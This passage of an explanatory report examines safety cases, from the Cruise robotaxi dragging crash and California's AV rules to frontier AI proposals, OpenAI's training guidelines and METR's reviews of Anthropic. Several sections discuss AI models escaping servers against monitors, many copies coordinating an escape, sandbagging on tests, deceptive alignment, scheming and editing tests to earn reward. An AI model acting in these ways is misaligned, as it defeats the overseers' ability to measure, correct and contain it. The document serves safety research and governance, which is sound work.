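Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a much worse failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then set off again and dragged her 20 feet before stopping with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

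Koopman reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from the reports of an external inquiry that Cruise had commissioned. The car dragged the pedestrian because it was designed to reach a minimal risk condition after a collision by moving to a safer place, and it had not detected that she was underneath. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he adds that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her, and then did not account for having just run over what it presumed was a person. The dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for remote staff to confirm that it could move.

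The first impact was unusual, and engineers could be forgiven for not foreseeing it. They could still have prevented the dragging by asking what would happen if the car pulled over with someone beneath it, a situation that many kinds of collision can cause. The FDA asks a similar question about pumps, whose alarms can themselves create hazards.

Nobody outside Cruise can say where its safety argument went wrong. California did not require a safety case at the time, so the company could keep whatever argument it had private. The inquiry's two reports, one of them a technical analysis of the causes, excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices from their scope. Haddon-Cave went through the Nimrod's hazard log entry by entry, but there is no public equivalent for Cruise, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers missed the hazard or found it and thought it too unlikely to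 matter. The crash is therefore poor evidence against safety cases, and better evidence that a company could put driverless cars on public roads without any outsider reading its reasons for thinking them safe.

Information from the road also failed to reach the people who needed it. The contractors who staffed remote assistance seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise did not volunteer the information to regulators. The state withdrew the company's permits after allegations that Cruise had shown the crash video only up to just before the dragging. General Motors later stopped funding the company, and the robotaxi service never returned.

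California's regulators had also lacked a moderate option. When Cruise cars were blocking emergency vehicles and freezing at junctions that August, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet.

### Where the law requires a review

Review of safety cases for automated vehicles was mostly voluntary until 2026, so not every field that adopted safety cases kept independent review. California's DMV could refuse a permit from the start, but it first accepted applications for driverless testing and deployment in 2018 and did not ask for a safety case until 2026. The federal road safety agency has never required one. According to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), the agency has encouraged companies to submit safety self-assessments for nearly a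 decade, but it neither approves them nor comments on them, and companies have tended to send general descriptions of their products.

Other countries are moving towards compulsory review. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two parallel texts. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, both rely more on a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark. One text is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it is sold. The other is a technical regulation that each country must turn into domestic law. According to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary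 of the draft, the second text would require periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Probably few cars have gone through either procedure yet.

In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency will decide whether to authorise self-driving vehicles under a 2024 Act. In June 2026 the government was still consulting on the safety principles for those decisions (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). It expects to have the detailed rules ready by the second half of 2027.

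California acted first, with rules of April 2026 that define a safety case in much the same words as the British Ministry of Defence uses. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* lists 14 elements for the safety case to cover, including likely hazards, remote operations, misuse, and testing for both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adds a strict form of bounded scope. The company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their declared operational design domain, and must submit an updated safety case when it wants to change certain operating conditions.

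Companies objected that this went beyond UL 4600's definition of a safety case, and that outside experts hired by the state might see their secrets. The DMV kept the broad requirement and promised confidentiality clauses in the experts' contracts, but it made concessions on other points. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the word "completed" from the definition because a safety case changes throughout a system's life. The DMV also accepted a description of how the evidence supports the case instead of the evidence itself, which might be very long and technical. It can ask for more information, and it can refuse a permit if it is not satisfied that the risk is reasonable, but the rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

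The new rules also let the DMV restrict where, when and how many cars a company runs, and it soon did so with Waymo. Some Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones in May 2026. The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway service from late July (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Three cars then entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV declared an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It kept the permit in place but changed it to exclude freeways, in effect removing them from the operational design domain. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states.

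Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 closure, and Waymo's cars still drive on ordinary streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which they had a lower crash rate than human drivers. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the department that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department acted both times because of what the cars had done on the road. To catch the problem earlier, a reviewer would have needed detailed evidence about how the cars behave around roadworks, which a company has to submit with its safety case only if the department asks for it.

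## Proposed safety cases for frontier AI

A general-purpose AI model may write code for a bank, tutor a child and answer questions about viruses, whereas a robotaxi only carries passengers, and its operational design domain limits where it can do so. The safety cases proposed for general-purpose models in 2024 dealt with this breadth mainly by covering only catastrophic risks. Most rested on the argument that the models of the time were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

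### A case that lasts for a deployment window

In the framework that Clymer and colleagues published in March 2024, a developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, will stay below a threshold such as 0.1%. The argument covers a "deployment window", the period for which the system will operate in a stated setting. To run the system for longer, the developer would need a fresh assessment.

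The developer works through six steps:

1. Describe everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the ordinary software and the staff who check flagged outputs, as well as the setting, such as a chat service for 1,000 test users.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with outcomes specific enough to check, for instance that no copy of the model leaves the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as that outsiders cannot steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
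4. Divide the whole into small groups of components, for example one copy of the model and the program that monitors it.
5. Estimate the chance that any one group causes one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Estimate the chance that several groups do so together.

The last two steps can use four types of argument, which the paper explains with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument would be that the robber is an infant, a control argument that the robber is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument that this robber does not steal. A deference argument would be that the head of a security company says the diamond is safe. For AI, this assurance would come from another AI system whose judgement people have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models became more powerful.

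Step five involves some arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 copies of a model each try once to escape from the company's servers, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and nobody reacts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.9%. But a developer that catches one copy trying to escape can shut down all the others. The model then gets out only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one, and with plenty of attempts the chance of that is

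P(succeeds) ÷ (P(succeeds) + P(caught)).

If the monitors catch 20% of attempts, this gives 0.01 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8%, compared with 1% if they catch 99%. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the monitors catch, and also on the company's willingness to withdraw a profitable product after one alarming event.

The formula treats attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues say this is wrong, because a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls, and they suggest allowing the model some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The formula also assumes that attempts come one after another. If all 1,000 copies act at the same moment, the developer has no time to react and the chance is back above 99.9%. The developer has to address this possibility in step six, and it is much harder to test, since it would require training a thousand copies to cooperate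 in seizing control of a mock company.

The framework proposes fairly strong review arrangements. An outside evaluator, perhaps a regulator or an industry committee, would approve or reject the deployment, and auditors could revoke the approval if new evidence undermined the safety case. A separate team of experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the evaluator hears both sides. No such evaluator existed for frontier AI when the paper came out.

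### Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues focused on what a safety case should contain. They divided it into four components and illustrated them with a hypothetical model available to anyone with a free online account.

The scope describes the model, its training, its safeguards and its users. It also limits how much the model can improve before the developer has to write a new case. The example allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and tools that people use with the model, and for some further training.

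The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model does not cross any of several "red lines", which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice build a weapon. The evidence includes test results, a consultation with experts about where to draw the lines, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much the model will improve after release.

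This evidence falls far short of establishing this objective. A developer relying on experience alone would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95% confident of meeting the target. The tests can show only that the model failed certain tasks, so the number depends almost entirely on the experts' judgement that a model below the red lines is that safe. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch is sound, and expected early cases to use broader objectives without numbers.

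They also call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually, because people use these models for almost anything. They suggest that safety cases may have to cover particular applications instead of a general release, which would make those cases much more like the ones for pumps and cars.

Review could stay inside the company, with one team writing the case, another checking it, and senior managers deciding. Buhl and colleagues call a capable review body essential, citing the Nimrod among other lessons, but say developers can start without waiting for outside reviewers. They think early cases will be experimental and warn decision-makers not to rely on them too much. This is sensible advice, but the managers who would have to follow it want to release the product.

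### The cyber template, from risk model to conclusion

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024) was the most detailed example of the period. Written by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, it shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. The template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a simpler relative of GSN, in which arguments connect broad claims to narrower ones that evidence can settle. It also records "defeaters", which are reasons why a step might fail.

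Goemans and colleagues' template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind, but develops the argument only for cyber risk. They set no numerical limit because they thought nobody could yet reliably test a frontier model against one. They then separate conventional cyberattacks, which experts understand from experience, from novel ones.

For conventional attacks, the developer first writes risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI system cannot raise this person to the next tier of skill, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers begin with the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system too weak for simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This reasoning is less reliable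 for AI models than for people, because a model can fail at a step that any trainee would manage and still be good at something most professionals find difficult.

Nobody can safely test the AI on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should predict success in a real attack. The proxy tasks here are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the AI can find vulnerabilities, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. The developer also needs a pass mark, and the best way to set it is to see how people at each skill level perform.

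Suppose a non-expert with an internet connection solves 4 of 40 challenges and an apprentice solves 16. The developer sets the limit for the AI system at 12 to leave a margin. Testers then run the system, with a person supervising and giving hints, and it solves 9. This supports the claim that the system cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level. But if the same model later solves 14 with better tools, the claim loses its support.

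A model can score low on a test because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer therefore has to argue that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Testers should try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it by training it further on examples of successful attacks. Fine-tuning gives some protection against both weak testing and sandbagging, although a government with a private collection of vulnerabilities might train the model better than the developer could.

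The argument then works back up from the test results. The system scored below the limit, so it cannot do the proxy tasks well enough, and therefore cannot give the non-expert the skills of an apprentice. Similar reasoning covers the other risk models, and together these arguments support the claim about conventional attacks. Each step also needs a supporting claim, for example that the challenges resemble real attacks or that the list of risk models is long enough. One defeater is that testers may have chosen tasks the model does badly, perhaps because the company wants to release it.

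Goemans and colleagues ask how a developer could know that it had found all the relevant risk models, and say this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. They also point out that their example measures skill but not the number of attacks. A model that teaches a criminal nothing new may still let that person attack a hundred targets in the time one used to take.

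Much of the template depends on how weak models were in 2024. Goemans and colleagues wrote that earlier models had not led to novel cyberattacks and that it was speculative whether later ones would. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. HAWK was not in use, so the attack harmed no one, but it makes novel attacks much harder to dismiss as speculative. Goemans and colleagues also thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That assumption is less safe for models that can recognise a test, although a model that recognises a test won't necessarily fail it on purpose.

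A developer can still use the structure for weaker models. With a strong model, the same tests would show that it helps attackers, so the developer would need a control or trustworthiness argument instead. Researchers had begun sketching those by 2025, including an AISI sketch of a control case and another that relies on AI systems debating each other to expose errors.

### Where the York engineers find fault

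Feakins and colleagues reviewed this work in 2026 and criticized, among other things, the half of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks. Its claim that the system poses no risk of such attacks rests on three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors for new threats, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has an emergency plan for taking the system offline. No argument connects this evidence to the claim.

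This criticism is not entirely fair as a point about notation, because branches of a GSN diagram normally end with a claim resting directly on evidence, as they do in Feakins and colleagues' own example. The problem is that the evidence supports a different claim. A plan for responding to new attacks can at best show that the developer will notice them and react before they do unacceptable harm, not that there will be none. If Goemans and colleagues had written out that argument, they would have needed a further claim that noticing and reacting takes less time than the attack does. That claim is false if, for example, the monitors take a week to spot an attack that does its damage in two days. Goemans and colleagues list this danger as a defeater, but nothing in their diagram addresses it.

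The engineers also object that the proposals concentrate on the moment of deployment. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, though they include internal use and suggest that others could adapt the method to training. Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard before containing it. For weapons knowledge, that could mean filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A developer that starts its safety case after training can no longer do this without retraining the model.

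The charge is weaker against Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to sketch the argument before training, use it to choose safeguards and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues accept that this advice follows good practice but find it brief. They are more critical of a 2025 AISI paper that proposes separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because they worry this would hide how decisions at one stage affect the next. The paper also implies that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for weaker systems. Feakins and colleagues reply that the opposite may be true, because people who cannot see inside a powerful system depend more on careful colleagues.

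Hazard analysis is a more serious gap. The 2024 proposals do look for dangers, but they start from a list of catastrophes that the researchers have already chosen. Clymer and colleagues ask a red team, whose job is to attack the system, to list ways that users or the AI could cause a catastrophe. They admit that the team will always miss some, so they ask it to be about as good at finding them as the people and systems it is trying to anticipate.

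Feakins and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has learned the wrong goal. In safety engineering this is a hazard whether it could cause billions of dollars of damage or would only flatter a vulnerable user into a bad decision, because severity is assessed later, as part of estimating risk. A search that discards anything below the threshold at the start may miss a small fault that would be disastrous across a million copies of the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend established techniques for finding hazards but do not apply one, which is understandable in a template but would not be in a finished case.

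The York researchers are less successful on how much risk to accept. They say that the severity of human extinction appears to be infinite, and that ALARP, the British test of whether a precaution is worth its cost, eases the difficulty. But if the severity were infinite, no cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the company would have to take every precaution, including never building the system. Even with ALARP, somebody has to decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable.

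Feakins and colleagues reject the idea of turning safety cases into hard standards, which would fix what a safety case leaves open to change. Clymer and colleagues worded the original recommendation inconsistently. A bullet point recommends hardening the cases themselves "where appropriate", but the fuller discussion is about hardening the *guidelines* for the cases as far as possible. Their example is a company rule that the developer must secure a model's weights once the model can copy itself across the internet. They want the argument behind each such rule to stay visible.

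Combining fixed rules with safety arguments is more reasonable than the criticism suggests, since aviation and carmaking do both. Buhl and colleagues offer a better version, in which regulators use safety cases for the newest models and gradually write rules for older, well-understood ones. Fixing a rule too soon is dangerous, because a rule that triggers when a model passes a particular test will protect nobody if the test misses the ability that matters. Britain's scheme for connected products has a similar weakness.

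The engineers also dismiss risk cases, pointing out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that outside experts shouldn't write the opposing argument. A rival team paid to disagree is a plausible remedy for the bias that Haddon-Cave found, and other safety engineers recommend something very similar.

### York's whole-system argument

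A larger York group had already offered an alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values such as privacy, an integrated case connects the technical and social sides, and a grounded case keeps the ordinary methods of safety engineering.

The case has four linked modules in GSN. The top module is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears the risks, and whether the division is fair. It rests on a safety argument about the whole system in its setting, such as a ship with its crew or a hospital with its staff. The safety argument rests on two modules about the AI models inside the system. One covers models with a single purpose and uses AMLAS, the six-stage process for machine-learned components. The other covers general-purpose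 models.

The scope is therefore a real system doing a particular job, and the group gives an example from intensive care. Under standard procedure, a nurse should have a written prescription before starting an infusion, but in an emergency the doctor may give the order orally and write the prescription afterwards. Software that refuses to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay an urgent drug, a hazard that tests of the model alone would not reveal.

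The hazard analysis also affects how engineers train the model. Some of the same researchers studied an AI system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes of dose are dangerous. The first version recommended one in 35% of cases, against 3% for the clinicians who treated the same patients. The engineers changed the information the system used and penalised large changes of dose during training, and the figure fell to 8%. This illustrates the development work that Feakins and colleagues find missing from the frontier AI proposals. But it involved a number that engineers could define and penalise, and nobody has a comparable number for whether a model would help a terrorist.

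Habli and colleagues express the four types of argument from 2024 as a GSN pattern for general-purpose models. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Trustworthy behaviour and credible AI advisers count as controls. The pattern improves on the 2024 version by requiring the developer to define "unacceptable outcome" and "credible AI advisor", but the underlying arguments are the same.

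The group thinks that a model cannot do harm on its own. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous only if someone wants one and can get the materials. This view fits chatbots quite well, but it fits AI agents less well because they can run code and place orders themselves. For behaviour that would be worrying in any setting, such as hiding abilities during tests, the group wants developers to ensure "with high confidence" that it does not occur, and to assess the safety risk once they know how people will use the model. The group does not explain how a developer could reach that confidence.

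Review is the least developed part. The people affected by the system, or representatives such as regulators, should examine and challenge the case and accept its trade-offs, but the paper gives none of them the power to stop a deployment. It says that designing frontier models for safety from the start is perhaps one of the hardest objectives, and that engineers may have to concentrate on the systems built around the models. It also asks for worked cases on real AI systems, which hardly existed at the time.

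### Eight steps from aircraft engineering

Robin Bloomfield, who also worked on the security cases described earlier, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, helped to develop structured safety cases. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they compare frontier AI with flight control and describe eight steps. Engineers define the environment, decide what the system should do in it, search for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it matches the specification, and put together the assurance case.

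By their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify software against its requirements. The failures come earlier, when the requirements overlook a hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight control software, the software did what its designers had specified, but they had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Much of the research on frontier AI is about testing what a model does. This corresponds to verification, which aircraft makers have largely mastered but which is far harder with a learned model.

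Bloomfield and Rushby explain why nobody can simply copy the eight steps. The first five depend on knowing where the system will be used, which the makers of a general-purpose model don't know. The next two depend on understanding how it works, which nobody does in enough detail. To address the first problem, they propose choosing a range of representative applications and doing the full analysis for each. If the method fails for a medical assistant and a coding agent, developers will at least know where it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby do not show how many applications would be enough to represent the rest.

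They also want a broader search for hazards than the 2024 proposals allow. Besides catastrophes, it would cover workers losing their jobs to systems that are merely good enough, and the spread of mediocre information. Small harms can become intolerable when a system repeats them at vast scale. For extreme events they borrow the design basis, which security engineers also use. A nuclear designer chooses the largest credible tsunami and shows the plant can survive it. For AI, the equivalent would be a set of worst credible misuses, though the pair doubt anyone could list enough of them.

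Their main technical suggestion is to use a guard, a separate and simpler component that blocks dangerous actions, instead of relying on the model for its own safety. Most of the safeguards they found in company plans were adjustments to the model, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Operators can protect a nuclear reactor by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything that happens in the core. A guard works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. That may be true of a program that must never delete a hospital's records, but it is much less true of a conversation about chemistry, where judging whether an answer is dangerous may take another AI model whose safety is just as hard to demonstrate.

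They ask writers of the assurance case to look for defeaters at every step and either refute them or openly accept them as remaining risks. They also recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe. Safety engineers do not all agree on this point, as Feakins and colleagues dismiss risk cases, which are similar. They say outside evaluators should be able to use the case to decide on deployment, and should be more independent when the system is more dangerous, but the pair do not say who should hold that power over AI companies.

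They say that current tests of AI models deliver very low confidence, while critical systems may need failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour. Reaching that level requires different methods, not more of the same testing. Engineers lack a theory that takes them "from something measured to something useful". The cyber template has this gap between a score on capture-the-flag challenges, which is measured, and the claim that the model will not help anyone attack a power grid, which would be useful. It relies on expert opinion and a few experiments with volunteers to connect the two.

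### Weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour

Feakins and colleagues end their criticism with their own example in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two dangers from the AI literature: that the model can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. For each danger, they argue separately about development, deployment and the period after deployment, and support each part with published research.

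The discussion of risk uses weapons as an example. The model learns about weapons from the science in its training data, which are too vast to clean completely. The developer can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this is imperfect and may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users. Another method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A person called the risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk of flattery.

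This improves on a single test before release because it records what the developer tried at each stage and why the next measure was necessary. A reader can ask whether the filtering was good enough, or why the developer accepted the side effect.

The treatment of deception is less convincing. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the risk of scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, and say the developer may accept what is left as residual risk. If 1% is the share of tasks on which the model schemes, it would still scheme on 10,000 tasks in a million. The figure also comes from tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. An engineer who accepts a residual risk from a valve knows roughly how the valve will behave, but here the rate of scheming is itself uncertain.

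The example also has some of the faults that its creators find in others. They present it as an illustration and intend to develop it, so it would be harsh to judge it as a finished case, but it does not tie the system to particular users or a particular setting. Its two dangers come from existing AI research rather than a new search for hazards. Their paper defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. By these definitions, knowledge of weapons is a hazard, but they call it a hazardous event. The example does not include a reviewer, and in their account of current practice, the developer is the risk owner who accepts the residual risk.

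The researchers acknowledge that frontier AI has few of the laws and standards that engineers in other industries use to derive requirements for each hazard. They hope that further work will supply these, along with reusable patterns of argument for language models.

### What the engineers would keep

None of these engineers thinks that safety cases are unsuitable for frontier AI, not even Feakins and colleagues, who criticise the 2024 proposals most strongly. Habli and colleagues call the research on dangerous capabilities significant and essential and include it as a module in their own structure, but they object to treating that module as the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby advocate assurance cases for AI but want them written with much more suspicion.

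Bloomfield and Rushby differ from the York researchers on how much adaptation can achieve. The York researchers mostly describe work that developers have left out, such as searching for hazards before training, and a company could start much of it now. Bloomfield and Rushby describe knowledge that nobody has, so if they are right, a company could follow every recommendation from York and still be unable to show that a highly dangerous model is safe enough.

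Buhl and colleagues think the lack of a convincing argument that very capable systems are safe is no reason to put off using safety cases. In their view, a developer that cannot write an adequate case for such a system should not deploy it.

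## How AI companies and outside reviewers worked in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies showed outsiders more of their safety work than before, and OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as for release. The engineers' charge that AI lacks independent review is therefore less true than it was in 2024. It still holds in one important respect, because outside reviewers can criticise the work but have no power to withhold approval.

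### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Feakins and colleagues had complained that AI safety cases start too late, at deployment. OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. The model may already be running code and using other software, so it can do damage long before anyone releases it.

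OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making safety cases "as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power" is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Bloomfield and Rushby had made a similar point about knowledge that nobody has. So for now, OpenAI's senior staff have to judge whether to continue based on documentation that falls short of a safety case.

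The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines") on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Under alignment training, OpenAI describes how it keeps the model from learning to misbehave. Software and people check the training data, and AI agents look for faulty tasks in which a model could score well by cheating. For example, if a task rewards a model for making a program pass its tests, and the model can edit the tests, it may learn to edit them instead of fixing the program. The company also wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

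Containment covers the sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model works, and the computers that run it. Staff repeatedly attack both to find weaknesses. They also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do during training, testing and use inside the company, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

OpenAI wants monitoring systems that catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, with a deadline for answering each high-priority alert. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. This is a good rule because it takes effect even when the people responsible are busy or reluctant. But a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought of may never set off an alert, so the rule depends on an earlier search for hazards.

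Another member of staff helps find what the training team missed by writing a dissenting report. This person looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The report is much like the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed and the counter-cases that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, except that someone on the company's own staff writes it.

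The documentation then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If three reviewers each had, hypothetically, an even chance of spotting a bad case and judged independently, at least one would stop it seven times out of eight. In practice they read the same document and work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, so they are likely to miss the same things. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the senior managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it may also mean that a research head reviews work he or she is responsible for.

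OpenAI also wants to open the cases to internal oversight bodies such as its Safety and Security Committee, and to give auditors enough access to check that the arguments hold. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan to pause every affected run at once. After a serious incident, it should find the cause, warn affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions. It should also be able to trace where it used a misaligned model, for example to write or score training data for other models.

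The scope of a safety argument is easier to define for a training run than for a general release. A training run takes place on known computers, with known staff, over a limited time, and without users who might do anything with the model. The model does change during the run, so the scope has to include a limit on how much it can change before the argument no longer holds. Still, the guidelines partly meet what the York engineers wanted. They are early guidelines, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

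OpenAI had a pressing reason to write safety cases. IT之家 reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its newest model around the same time, as more reports emerged of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, came close to requiring a safety case. It called for an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

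The third version of Anthropic's policy is looser. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the company had given up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Flexibility is useful while the methods are immature, but it means that a failed safety case no longer commits the company to slow down or stop.

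Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has much of the structure of a safety case. The section on misalignment starts with a threat model and definitions, then defends eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that Anthropic's controls would probably mitigate harm from kinds of misalignment it already knows about. The seventh, that the threat modelling is sufficient, has the same purpose as the argument FDA asks pump makers to give that their hazard analysis is complete.

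The third and most ambitious claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and its tests of them. None of the four uses a term stronger than "unlikely", and two use only "somewhat unlikely".

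Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these may not be. A model that is good at hiding its aims would mislead its testers, and if its predecessors were also good at hiding theirs, Anthropic's experience with them would be falsely reassuring.

The report's assessment ends with a list of limitations and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may well find mistakes in the text, but readers can rely on its review only as far as they have reason to trust Claude.

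Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" more directly. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches certain dangerous levels of capability, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. That body can refuse, but the company appoints it. Outside reviewers criticised the limited hazard assessment in the company's safety case on scheming, but they had no authority to refuse it.

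### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the companies' claims about them, did much of the outside review in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, including Google. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. They decided which of the private information METR could publish. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases.

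In September Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how the company trains its models. The company began the arrangement on 15 October with six METR staff. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

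METR's best-known review that autumn came out five days later but predated these terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

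Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

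These judgements are compatible. In safety-case terms, the reviewers accepted the top-level claim but rejected much of the argument for it. They were left with an inability argument, that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and this gets weaker with each more capable model. If Anthropic's next report uses the same methods on a model that could cause a catastrophe, it will have the same weaknesses, and METR's reason for agreeing will no longer apply.

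METR read Anthropic's reports, found the argument inadequate and published that finding, as an independent reviewer should. QinetiQ, by contrast, signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports. HSE could have refused to accept a case with such weak reasoning, whereas METR's criticism did not oblige Anthropic to change anything.

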